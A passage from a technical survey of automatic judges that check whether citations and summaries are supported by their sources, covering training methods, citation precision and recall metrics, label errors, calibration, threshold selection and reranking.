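The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them, giving 0.67. The low score in the third column shows which sentence lacks support. When the same model received the whole article and summary at once, it gave a probability of 0.91 and missed the error. Because a single high score can be a fluke, a second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

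Comparing pairs of sentences works poorly for the claim about Harrison's age, because his birth date and the release date are often in different sentences. Laban and colleagues therefore also tried larger blocks. With a model trained only on MultiNLI, balanced accuracy was 56.4% on whole texts and 73.5% when the judge compared each summary sentence with two article sentences at a time. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised these figures to 72.1% and 74.7%, so the choice of chunk size mattered much less.

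AlignScore, a judge from 2023, uses larger chunks and more varied training data. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's training data come from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase, information retrieval and summarization. Each example pairs a context with a claim and has a label for how well they match. To score a text, AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them. A chunk of that size can hold both of Harrison's dates if they are within a few paragraphs of each other.

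### Training on synthetic errors

AlignScore used 4.7 million training examples. The MiniCheck team instead made 14,000 examples designed to require checking every fact in a sentence and combining evidence from several places, both of which earlier checkers did badly.

The first method starts from a claim written by a person. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For Harrison's age, one sentence could give his birth date and the other the album's release date. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences, which becomes a supported example. It also rewrites the document without one of them, such as the birth date. If a further check by GPT-4 shows that the remaining material no longer supports the fact, the new document becomes an unsupported example. The two documents can be nearly identical,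 so a checker has to detect the missing sentence to tell them apart.

The second method starts from real documents, so that the training texts are closer to those the checker will be used on. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document, and the team removes sentences from that part one at a time and labels which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still support. In both methods, automatic checks determine many of the labels, so the small checker may learn the larger model's mistakes.

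The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and also trained on 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI. On the team's benchmark of about 13,000 claims, it came within a percentage point of GPT-4's balanced accuracy. The team also compared the size and cost of the judges:

| Judge | Parameters | Training examples | Cost of checking the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AutoAIS model | 11 billion | 1.7 million | $7.39 |
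| SummaC (simpler version) | 60 million | 371,000 | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (best model) | 770 million | 35,000 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | not listed | none for this task | $107 |

These are prices from 2024, but a large difference in cost matters when a judge has to score millions of outputs during training.

MiniCheck assumes that each claim can be supported by a single document. Its developers say that joining documents into one input would remove this limit, but their benchmark contains no claims that need more than one document.

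### More labels, or a written rubric

A low score doesn't show what is wrong with a statement, so AttrScore, a judge developed by Yue and colleagues, uses three labels. An answer is "attributable" if its source fully supports it, "contradictory" if the source contradicts it, and "extrapolatory" if the source doesn't contain enough information to check it. For example, an answer that put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% is contradictory because its source gave 3.81%. Another answer, which gave a record price for gas in California, is extrapolatory because the article it cited mentioned only the national average and the number of states with prices above $5.

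Yue's team built training examples by altering question-answering data. In one example, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, and the answer is Paul. Changing the answer to Phillip, or changing Paul to John in the source, produces a contradiction. Replacing the source with an article about the letter "thorn" produces an extrapolatory example. The team checked 50 of the test examples made this way and found that 84% had the right label.

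The extra labels are mainly useful for repairs, because a contradictory answer needs correcting while an extrapolatory one may only need a better source. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) also separates sources that are relevant but insufficient from irrelevant ones. For a simple pass or fail, *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) merged AttrScore's two failure labels into one. That study also compared judges on three kinds of document. MiniCheck did best on questions about research papers, and the T5 model from Honovich's group did best on Wikipedia questions and government reports.

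Developers can also write a rubric and give it to a general language model with the source and the answer. Yue and colleagues tried this as well, with a prompt that defined the two kinds of error. A rubric needs no training data, and a developer can change the standard by editing a sentence. But even a small change in wording can change what the judge measures.

*Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, 2024) used the name AutoAIS for a prompt that asked whether an answer was factually correct, given the question and an entire book. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could process all 732,000 tokens of *Les Misérables* at once, so the book didn't need to be split into chunks. The judge passed 92.2% of the answers that Gemini had written with the book and 87.7% of those it had written without it. For *The Wild Huntress*, a much less famous novel, the figures were 90.0% and 27.3%.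 Gemini had evidently learned a lot about *Les Misérables* in training. The judge had the same training, so its verdicts may also have been based on that training when they should have been based on the text.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers need to combine these judgements to evaluate an answer with several citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automatically measures citation recall and citation precision with the same T5 model as AutoAIS. Each sentence counts as a statement and can cite up to three 100-word passages.

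A statement gets a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it gets 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

A citation's precision is 1 if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- the passage does not entail the statement by itself;
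- the other cited passages still entail the statement without it.

The answer's precision is the average over its citations. For example, an answer might have three statements. The first cites passages A and B, but only A supports it. The second cites passage C, which does not support it, and the third has no citation.

| Statement | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
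| 2 | 0 | C: 0 |
| 3 | 0 | no citations |

citation recall = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 statements = 1/3

citation precision = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 citations = 1/3

The calculation assumes that adding B to the premise does not change the judge's verdict on the first statement. Precision and recall are equal here only by coincidence. Removing B would raise only precision, and removing the third statement would raise only recall, in each case to 1/2.

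If two passages each fully support a statement, ALCE counts both as precise, because a reader may welcome a second source for something like medical advice. It handles partial support less well. Suppose one passage gives Harrison's birth date, another gives the album's release date, and a third states that he was 25 when the album came out. ALCE counts the first two as irrelevant, since neither is sufficient alone and the third supports the claim without them. Without the third passage, it would count both as precise.

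The definition of precision can greatly affect the score. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 outputs with ALCE's metric and with a revised one. Precision was 39.5% with ALCE's metric and 72.3% with the revised one, while recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

The metrics are more informative when researchers change one part of a system at a time. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT ambiguous factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and recall was 73.6%. When ChatGPT instead answered from memory and a retrieval program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, recall fell to 26.7%. The answers were almost as correct (38.3%, down from 40.4%, on ALCE's measure), so the loss was mainly in the citations.

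*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed the citations from answers by Llama-3.1-70B and had a much smaller model add new ones to the same text, so only the citations changed. Recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, and precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%.

### How often citations support the text in practice

The first large measurement of public systems used human raters. In 2023, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* found that citations fully supported about 52% of statements. Recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Precision averaged 74.5% across four search engines and ranged from 63.6% to 89.5%. The models behind such products have changed several times since, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

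The more recent *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models on deep research, in which a model searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. The researchers ran the models in their own research agent, so the results reflect the models more directly than they reflect any commercial product. A program extracted each claim and its citation and downloaded the cited page. A language model then gave the pair a 1 if the page supported the claim, and a 0 if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. The team calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

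For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Three open models scored between 24% and 51% and often failed to produce a report with citations. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

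Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. They attribute the decline in support to information overload.

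The scoring method may explain part of the decline. It scored each citation separately, so a claim that combines facts from two pages and cites both can fail on both citations. Reports based on more searches probably contain more such claims. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model had not meant it to cover. The sample may also be small. The paper mentions 130 queries, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which does not fit 130 and suggests a smaller number per model. The decline is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

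Fabricated references are a separate problem. Onweller's team reports citation hallucination rates of 11% to 57% across commercially deployed models, citing CiteAudit, a 2026 study of references in scientific writing.

In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) at the Technical University of Darmstadt made a more controlled comparison. They tested ten open models of up to 32 billion parameters on questions with about 20 documents each. They knew which documents contained the evidence, so they could check citations without an automatic judge. They could also look only at correct answers, which separates bad citations from bad answers.

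Every model with at least 3 billion parameters found the right document more than 95% of the time when one was enough, but the best model found 76% of the evidence when the answer depended on a chain of two to four documents. One example question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another gives the date of a coup there. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer and were more likely to leave out earlier documents in the chain. This test did not involve live web searches, so it cannot confirm the figures from PricewaterhouseCoopers, but it shows that models can answer correctly from several documents without citing all of them.

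## How accurate and well calibrated the judges are

An automatic judge can rank systems well and still be unreliable about individual answers. Bohnet and colleagues found this in a 2022 study of systems that answered real Google queries and cited one Wikipedia paragraph for each answer. They compared AutoAIS, the automatic judge, with the majority vote of five raters on each system's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions.

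### Ranking systems and choosing passages

Across systems, the share of answers that passed AutoAIS had a correlation of 0.96 with the share that passed human AIS. Exact match, an older measure that compares an answer's wording with a reference answer, had a correlation of only 0.45. For single answers from one system, AutoAIS's correlation with human raters was much lower and more variable, and Bohnet's team advised against relying on scores for individual answers.

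Automatic scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still be inaccurate. AutoAIS gave the best system 66.3%, close to the raters' 65.5%, but it gave 41.5% to a system that generated both the answer and the web address of its source from memory, which the raters scored at 46.0%. AutoAIS and the raters can also rank systems with similar scores differently. Of two systems that looked for a source after answering, the one that scored 2.3 points higher on AutoAIS scored 1.2 points lower with the raters, though the raters' difference is small enough that it could be chance.

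Some arithmetic shows how a judge that makes many mistakes can still rank systems correctly. Suppose it passes 90% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones. If a share s of a system's answers is supported, the system's automatic score is

score = 0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7 × s

Suppose that, for every system, a judge is wrong about one supported answer in ten and one unsupported answer in five. It would give a system with 40% support a score of 48%, and one with 60% support a score of 62%. Plotted against true support, the scores of all systems would fall on one straight line, so the correlation would be perfect despite the judge's errors.

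This only works if the judge's error rates are the same for every system. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of prompting Google's Gemini to answer questions with citations. One cited whole documents, and the other selected short excerpts first and wrote the answer from them. AutoAIS scored them 49.8% and 89.3%, while human annotators scored them 87.6% and 94.4%. Both ranked the excerpt system higher, but the gap was about 40 points with AutoAIS and about 7 with human annotators. One possible reason is length, since the whole-document citations averaged 2,153 tokens per sentence. The two evaluations may also have treated sentences without citations differently, and these made up 27% of the whole-document system's sentences.

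When a system uses the judge to choose between candidates, the errors no longer average out. Suppose a system retrieves 50 passages for an answer and only one supports it. The judge above will pass about ten of the 49 wrong passages, so a system that picks at random among all the passages that pass will choose the right one only about 9% of the time. Real judges do better because they give graded scores and most wrong passages are easy to reject, but selection still favors the passages they overrate.

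Bohnet's team tested selection by using AutoAIS to choose each answer's source from 50 retrieved passages. For the best system that retrieved passages before answering, human AIS rose from 65.5% to 71.4%. Some of that gain may have come from better answers, because the system also wrote its answers from the chosen passages. For the best system that retrieved passages after answering, human AIS rose from 55.6% to 59.0% with the answers unchanged, so selection itself helped. However, both systems' human scores were lower than expected from their AutoAIS scores, based on a straight line fitted to the other systems, because choosing by AutoAIS had raised the AutoAIS score more than it raised actual support.

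The team therefore reported only human AIS scores for these two systems and encouraged other researchers not to evaluate a system with a judge that is also one of its components.

### Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact

The usual benchmark for comparing judges is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* assembled from ten existing datasets and which now has eleven. Each example consists of a document, a claim and a human label. Language models wrote nearly all the claims, and *MiniCheck* excluded datasets with deliberately inserted errors, so the mistakes are ones that models make in practice.

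*GauntletScore* (2026) presents a checker that matched the best published results on the benchmark's leaderboard in November 2026. Its balanced accuracy varies widely between datasets, and a judge that guessed would score 50%:

| Dataset | Claims | Balanced accuracy of *GauntletScore* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Answers paired with evidence found afterwards | 90.6 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 89.3 |
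| RAGTruth | Text generated from supplied documents | 87.8 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their citations | 81.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Answers paired with evidence found afterwards | 80.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 80.4 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from search engines | 77.5 |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 76.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries | 75.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 74.7 |
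| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 60.0 |

The average is 79.5%. Two of the checker's components average 77.9% and 77.3% when they work alone, so combining them adds about two points.

Much smaller judges come close. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The same model scored 57.5% when trained to give only the verdict. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts also did worse than training on written reasoning, and the resulting model tended to pass claims that reused the document's wording.

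These averages may not hold for other subjects. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims outside the benchmark, the small model scored 64.7% and MiniCheck scored 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

### Errors in the labels

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are errors in the benchmark. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. They had already discarded about 42% of their original pool because a language model had labelled the statements unclear when read alone. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation," which is unclear unless the reader knows what "this" refers to.

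Four language models then judged the remaining examples. Where at least one model disagreed with the human label, other models checked whether its reasoning was complete and sound. This left 344 examples, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. The human label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the whole set), and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong in the other 68.

Missing context caused the largest share of the ambiguity (38%), followed by vague or ambiguous language (30%) and background knowledge (20%). One case depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Others depended on rounding, such as whether "1000" matches a source that gives 1000.3.

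After Seo's team corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, all nine judges in the comparison scored about 8 to 13 points higher. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. It had agreed with the original labels on ambiguous examples more often than the other judges, which had helped its earlier ranking.

The cleaned set probably favors language models somewhat. The team reviewed only examples where a model disagreed with the label, so it could not find errors that the annotators and all four models shared. It left those four models out of the ranking, but the other language models may make similar errors.

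Most of the corrections also changed labels from unsupported to supported. The number of unsupported examples fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported ones rose from 872 to 897, even though the team had removed the ambiguous cases. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21. If the rest of the benchmark has similar errors, judges accept fewer unsupported claims than its labels suggest.

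### Similar accuracy, different errors

Two judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. The false acceptance rate, the share of unsupported claims that a judge passes, is the most important figure for a system that shows readers only the claims that pass.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared two judges on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, 45 from each dataset. One judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a short prompt. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which do Rosario founded. The company sells a product that includes claim verification and is a paying customer of both models' vendors.

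| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Supported claims passed | 82% | 73% |
| Unsupported claims passed (false acceptance rate) | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Share of passed claims that were supported | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

Balanced accuracy is the average over the eleven datasets, while the next three rows pool all the claims. The accuracy difference of 0.56 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points in either direction, so this sample is not enough to tell which judge is more accurate. Jev is more lenient, with a false acceptance rate 9.1 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's (interval 4.6 to 13.6). GPT-6 Astra is the safer filter, but it rejects more than a quarter of the supported claims.

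Both judges were wrong on 66 claims, about three times the number expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may be label errors like those Seo and colleagues found, but nobody has relabeled these claims. Shared errors also limit how many of one judge's mistakes a second judge can correct.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found larger differences in leniency. Like Onweller's team, they work at PricewaterhouseCoopers. They created a long report on subjects from beekeeping to black holes and altered about 60% of its claims. For example, one claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook in which the sum is infinite. The report contained 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six language models proposed labels, and a person reviewed them all. 18.4% of the citations supported their claims.

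Eight judges then scored the pairs. Leung's team measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of passed citations that are good with the share of good citations that pass:

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false acceptances + false rejections)

The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the confidence intervals all overlapped. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores (0.671 and 0.649), but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of good citations, the lowest share of any judge, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%, the highest. These figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini passed about 14% of bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. They also imply that about 57% of the citations GPT-5.4-mini passed were good, compared with about 84% for GPT-OSS-120B.

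Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is rejecting good citations. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini must have accepted about 71 bad citations while rejecting about 21 good ones. The study also used only one document, and two of the eight judges had helped propose the labels. Its strongest result is that judges with similar F1 scores can have very different error rates. Price did not predict accuracy well, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

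### What a pass means

How far a reader can trust a claim that passes depends on both the judge's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of claims given to the judge that are supported. Suppose the judge that passes 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones is given 1,000 claims.

If 60% are supported, it passes 540 of the 600 supported claims and 80 of the 400 unsupported ones:

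540 / (540 + 80) = 87% of passed claims are supported

If only 20% are supported, it passes 180 of 200 supported claims and 160 of 800 unsupported ones:

180 / (180 + 160) = 53% of passed claims are supported

The judge's balanced accuracy is 85% in both cases, but with the lower base rate, a claim that passes is only slightly more likely than not to be supported. Both base rates are realistic, since citation support varied widely in the deep research tests by Onweller's team.

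A low base rate also makes leniency more harmful. In the comparison by Do Rosario and Atef, 60% of claims were supported, and claims passed by GPT-6 Astra were 4.5 points more likely to be supported than those passed by Jev. With the same error rates and a base rate of 20%, about 56% of the claims passed by GPT-6 Astra would be supported, compared with about 47% for Jev.

### Measuring calibration

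Many judges give a probability as well as a verdict. A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% chance of support should be supported.

A reliability curve shows how well calibrated a judge is. Researchers group the claims into bins by the probability the judge gave them, then plot the share of claims in each bin that are supported against the bin's average probability. A perfectly calibrated judge produces a diagonal line. Points above the line mean the judge's probabilities are too low, and points below it mean they are too high.

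Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average distance between probability and outcome, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |average probability − share supported|

A judge can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If 60% of the claims are supported and a judge gives every claim a probability of 0.6, its ECE is zero, but it cannot separate supported claims from unsupported ones. The Brier score avoids this problem by comparing each probability with its own outcome, which is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one:

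Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. The judge that always answers 0.6 gets 0.24, while a judge that is always certain and right gets 0.

Do Rosario and Atef measured an ECE of 0.099 and a Brier score of 0.153 for Jev. With fifteen bins instead of ten, the ECE was 0.107, so judges' ECEs are comparable only when they use the same bins. The largest error was near the bottom of the scale, where Jev gave claims about a 5% chance of support and 29% of them were supported. Its probabilities between 0.92 and 0.98 were somewhat too high. Do Rosario and Atef could not compare GPT-6 Astra's calibration because OpenAI's interface does not return the model's probabilities.

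A judge's scores may also separate supported claims from unsupported ones better than its confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Jev gave a random supported claim a higher probability than a random unsupported one 87% of the time. But when Do Rosario and Atef compared a correct verdict with an incorrect one, Jev's confidence was higher for the correct one only 72% of the time. The lower figure matters when a developer uses confidence to decide which claims need a second check.

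Using probabilities can even make a system's overall score match human ratings less well. Slobodkin and colleagues scored texts with the AutoAIS model, either by counting the sentences that passed or by averaging the probabilities. They compared both scores with human ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match exactly. Counting gave 0.466 and averaging gave 0.348. With a newer entailment model, the figures were 0.455 and 0.341.

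A likely explanation is that the human score also counts yes/no verdicts. The difference between probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95 may reflect a sentence's wording more than its support, and averaging lets that difference affect the score. This is a reason to be careful with RARR's version of AutoAIS, which averages probabilities. The human ratings were also noisy, with agreement between three annotators, corrected for chance, of only 0.37 on a sample of 101 sentences.

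### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.5 treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a developer can set the threshold from the costs instead. Passing a claim with probability p of support has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false rejection. Passing is cheaper when

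p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

If showing a reader an unsupported claim is four times as bad as withholding a supported one, a claim should be shown only when the judge's probability that it is supported is at least 0.8. This threshold is correct only if about 80% of the claims the judge scores at 0.8 are in fact supported.

A developer can also let the judge decide only when it is confident and send the other claims to a person or a stronger model. Do Rosario and Atef tried this with Jev:

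| Share of claims Jev decides | Passed claims that were supported | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 83% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 56% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

The figures cover only the claims that Jev decided, so the strictest setting leaves almost two-thirds of the work to someone else.

They then simulated sending the claims Jev was unsure about to GPT-6 Astra. This combination reached a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at about a third of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra alone, but its false acceptance rate was 19.2%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone. Sending a similar share of claims chosen at random cost about the same and reached 73.4%, and the sample was too small to tell whether the two methods differed in accuracy. The savings therefore came from sending fewer claims to GPT-6 Astra, and using Jev's confidence to choose them may have added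 little.

The experiment also shows why developers should not choose a threshold on the same examples they use to report results. When Do Rosario and Atef chose and tested the threshold on the same claims, balanced accuracy was 75.8%. When they chose it on four-fifths of the claims and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation, balanced accuracy was 74.1%. With 495 labeled claims, the best threshold also depended largely on chance. Over 1,000 repetitions, the procedure usually picked one of two thresholds, and one of them sent almost four times as many claims to GPT-6 Astra as the other.

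### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration adjusts a judge's scores without retraining the judge. In Platt scaling, a common method, a developer takes a set of labeled examples that the judge was not trained on and fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

Platt scaling fits two parameters, a and b. If a judge's scores are too extreme, a smaller a pulls the probabilities towards the middle, while b shifts them all up or down. The order of the claims stays the same as long as a is positive. Platt scaling can therefore correct general overconfidence, but it cannot fix a judge that gives an unsupported claim a high score because the claim repeats the source's words.

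A recalibrated judge also depends on the base rate of its labeled examples. If only the base rate changes, and the judge's scores for supported and unsupported claims keep the same distributions, a developer can correct for this with odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a judge gives a claim a well-calibrated probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, when 60% of claims are supported. If the share of supported claims falls to 20%, the base-rate odds go from 1.5 to 0.25, so the claim's odds become 9 × 0.25 / 1.5 = 1.5, a probability of 0.6.

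Multiplying each label's probability by its own weight can change a judge's verdict. In *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, Li, Li and Wan (2026) built a judge that compares a claim with a scientific paper and chooses one of four labels: "supported", "overstated" if the paper supports only a weaker version of the claim, "same topic" if it covers the topic without providing the evidence, or "irrelevant". The judge chose "same topic" too often, so they multiplied the probability of "supported" by 1.40, "overstated" by 0.90 and "same topic" by 0.65, left "irrelevant" unchanged, and picked the label with the highest result. If the judge gives "same topic" a probability of 0.50 and "supported" 0.40, the weighted values are 0.325 and 0.56, so the verdict changes to "supported".

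The weights raised the average F1 over the four labels from 84.6% to 87.0%. But Li and colleagues chose them partly using scores from the same test, so some of the gain may not be real. When they chose weights on half of their development data and tested them on the other half, the weights raised the score in four of five trials, by about 0.4 to 1.1 points. They call the method calibration, but note that it is meant to improve the verdicts and does not make the probabilities more accurate. A higher weight for "supported" makes the judge more lenient, which may be the wrong change for a filter.

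### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some statistical methods choose a score threshold and guarantee a limit on the error rate among the outputs that pass. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the distribution of the scores, even if they are poorly calibrated. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested such methods on scores that predict whether a model has solved a math problem. The paper did not test judges of support, but the same statistics apply to them.

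The developer chooses two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable error rate among accepted outputs. The second, δ, is the highest acceptable chance that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks this limit. A standard version then works as follows:

1. Collect labeled outputs that played no part in training the judge.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the outputs above it and the errors among them.
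3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate above each threshold.
4. Use the most permissive threshold whose limit is no higher than α. If there is none, accept nothing.

The procedure needs a fair number of labels even if the developer finds no errors in the accepted outputs. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding no errors in m accepted outputs would be 0.9 to the power m, which falls below 10% at 22 outputs. That is enough to test a single threshold. With 20 candidate thresholds, each one gets a twentieth of δ, or 0.5%, and the minimum rises to 51 outputs with no errors, or about 195 if 5% of them are errors. These numbers count only outputs above the threshold, so the developer has to label more.

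The guarantee assumes that the labeled outputs and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the labels are correct. If the labels were as unreliable as those in LLM-AggreFact, the guarantee would cover agreement with the annotators, which can differ from whether the sources support the text.

The guarantee can also be misleading when the procedure usually finds no threshold and accepts nothing, because accepting nothing counts as a success. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure found a threshold in only 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds broke the limit. The guarantee still held because the failure rate across all trials was far below 10%. Most such failures were small, typically exceeding the limit by 4% to 12% of its value. Balaji recommends reporting how often the procedure finds a threshold.

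### New data and selected outputs

If the data change, the first assumption fails. With the judge from the earlier example, 13% of passed claims are unsupported when 60% of all claims are supported, and 47% when only 20% are. A threshold that meets a 15% limit on the first set of claims therefore fails to meet it on the second, even though the judge's error rates are the same. Those error rates may also change if the new documents are longer or more technical.

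Balaji set thresholds for accepting outputs on school math problems and applied them to other reasoning tasks, in 72 combinations of model, task and score. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error rate among accepted outputs was typically 94% of the rate for all outputs on the new task, so the thresholds lowered it very little.

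Selection by the same score changes the data too, even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a system writes n answers to a question, none of them supported, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge passes each unsupported answer with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8 to the power n

If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported answers and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 20% for one unsupported answer, 83% for eight and more than 99% for 32. In practice, answers to the same question often share their errors, so the chance would rise more slowly. Even so, a developer who sets a threshold using single answers learns little about how well it works on the highest-scoring of 32.

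Balaji's experiments also showed the effect, but it was smaller. For one score, the error rate among accepted outputs rose from 0.87 times the limit with a single output to 1.52 times with the best of 32. It also rose above the limit in two of the three other cases he highlights, and stayed level in the third.

Developers can restore the guarantee by labeling outputs that went through the same selection and setting the threshold on those. When the selection picked the best of 32 candidates, however, the procedure then accepted at most 0.5% of outputs in three of the four cases. The new threshold is also valid only for that number of candidates and that version of the model, so a developer who trains the model against the judge's score would need new labels as the model changes.

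## Using a judge while text is generated or revised

Before a reader sees the text, a system can use a judge's scores to choose among several answers, pick the next word, or decide which sentences to rewrite or delete. Each of these uses lets the judge's mistakes into the text. The most useful evidence of whether the text improved therefore comes from people or from a held-out judge, one that the system did not use to produce the text.

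### Choosing among finished candidates

In reranking, a system generates several candidates, a judge scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change, and beam search already produces the candidates. Reranking helps only if some candidate is better than the default one and the judge scores it highest.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested reranking with five entailment models on CNN/DailyMail news summaries. They scored each summary by averaging the scores of its sentences' best matches in the article, as the simpler version of SummaC later did. Crowdworkers labeled five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. Reranking could change whether the chosen summary was correct only for the 107 articles whose candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries.

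On those 107 articles, the summarizer's top-ranked summary was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Reranking with the best entailment model, a version of Google's BERT, lowered this to 28.0%. It fixed 25 summaries but also replaced 10 correct ones with incorrect ones. Two older models lowered the error rate by three or four points. The other two raised it, one of them to 51.4%, slightly worse than the 50.7% expected from picking at random.

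The team then reranked 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. They did not have the BERT model for this test, so they used ESIM, one of the two older models that had helped slightly. Reranking fixed 11 summaries but spoiled 14, so the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. That difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement.

Falke and colleagues suggest two causes. The entailment models had learned from other kinds of text, such as photo captions, and did not transfer well to news. They also relied on words shared by the article and the summary. One article reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary said the home was "built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability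 of at least 96%, probably because nearly all its words are in the article. The longer list of candidates may also have given the judge more summaries to overrate.

Later entailment models were trained on pairs that differ in only a few words. Reranking sources with AutoAIS raised human ratings in the 2022 study by Bohnet's team.

### Combining several metrics

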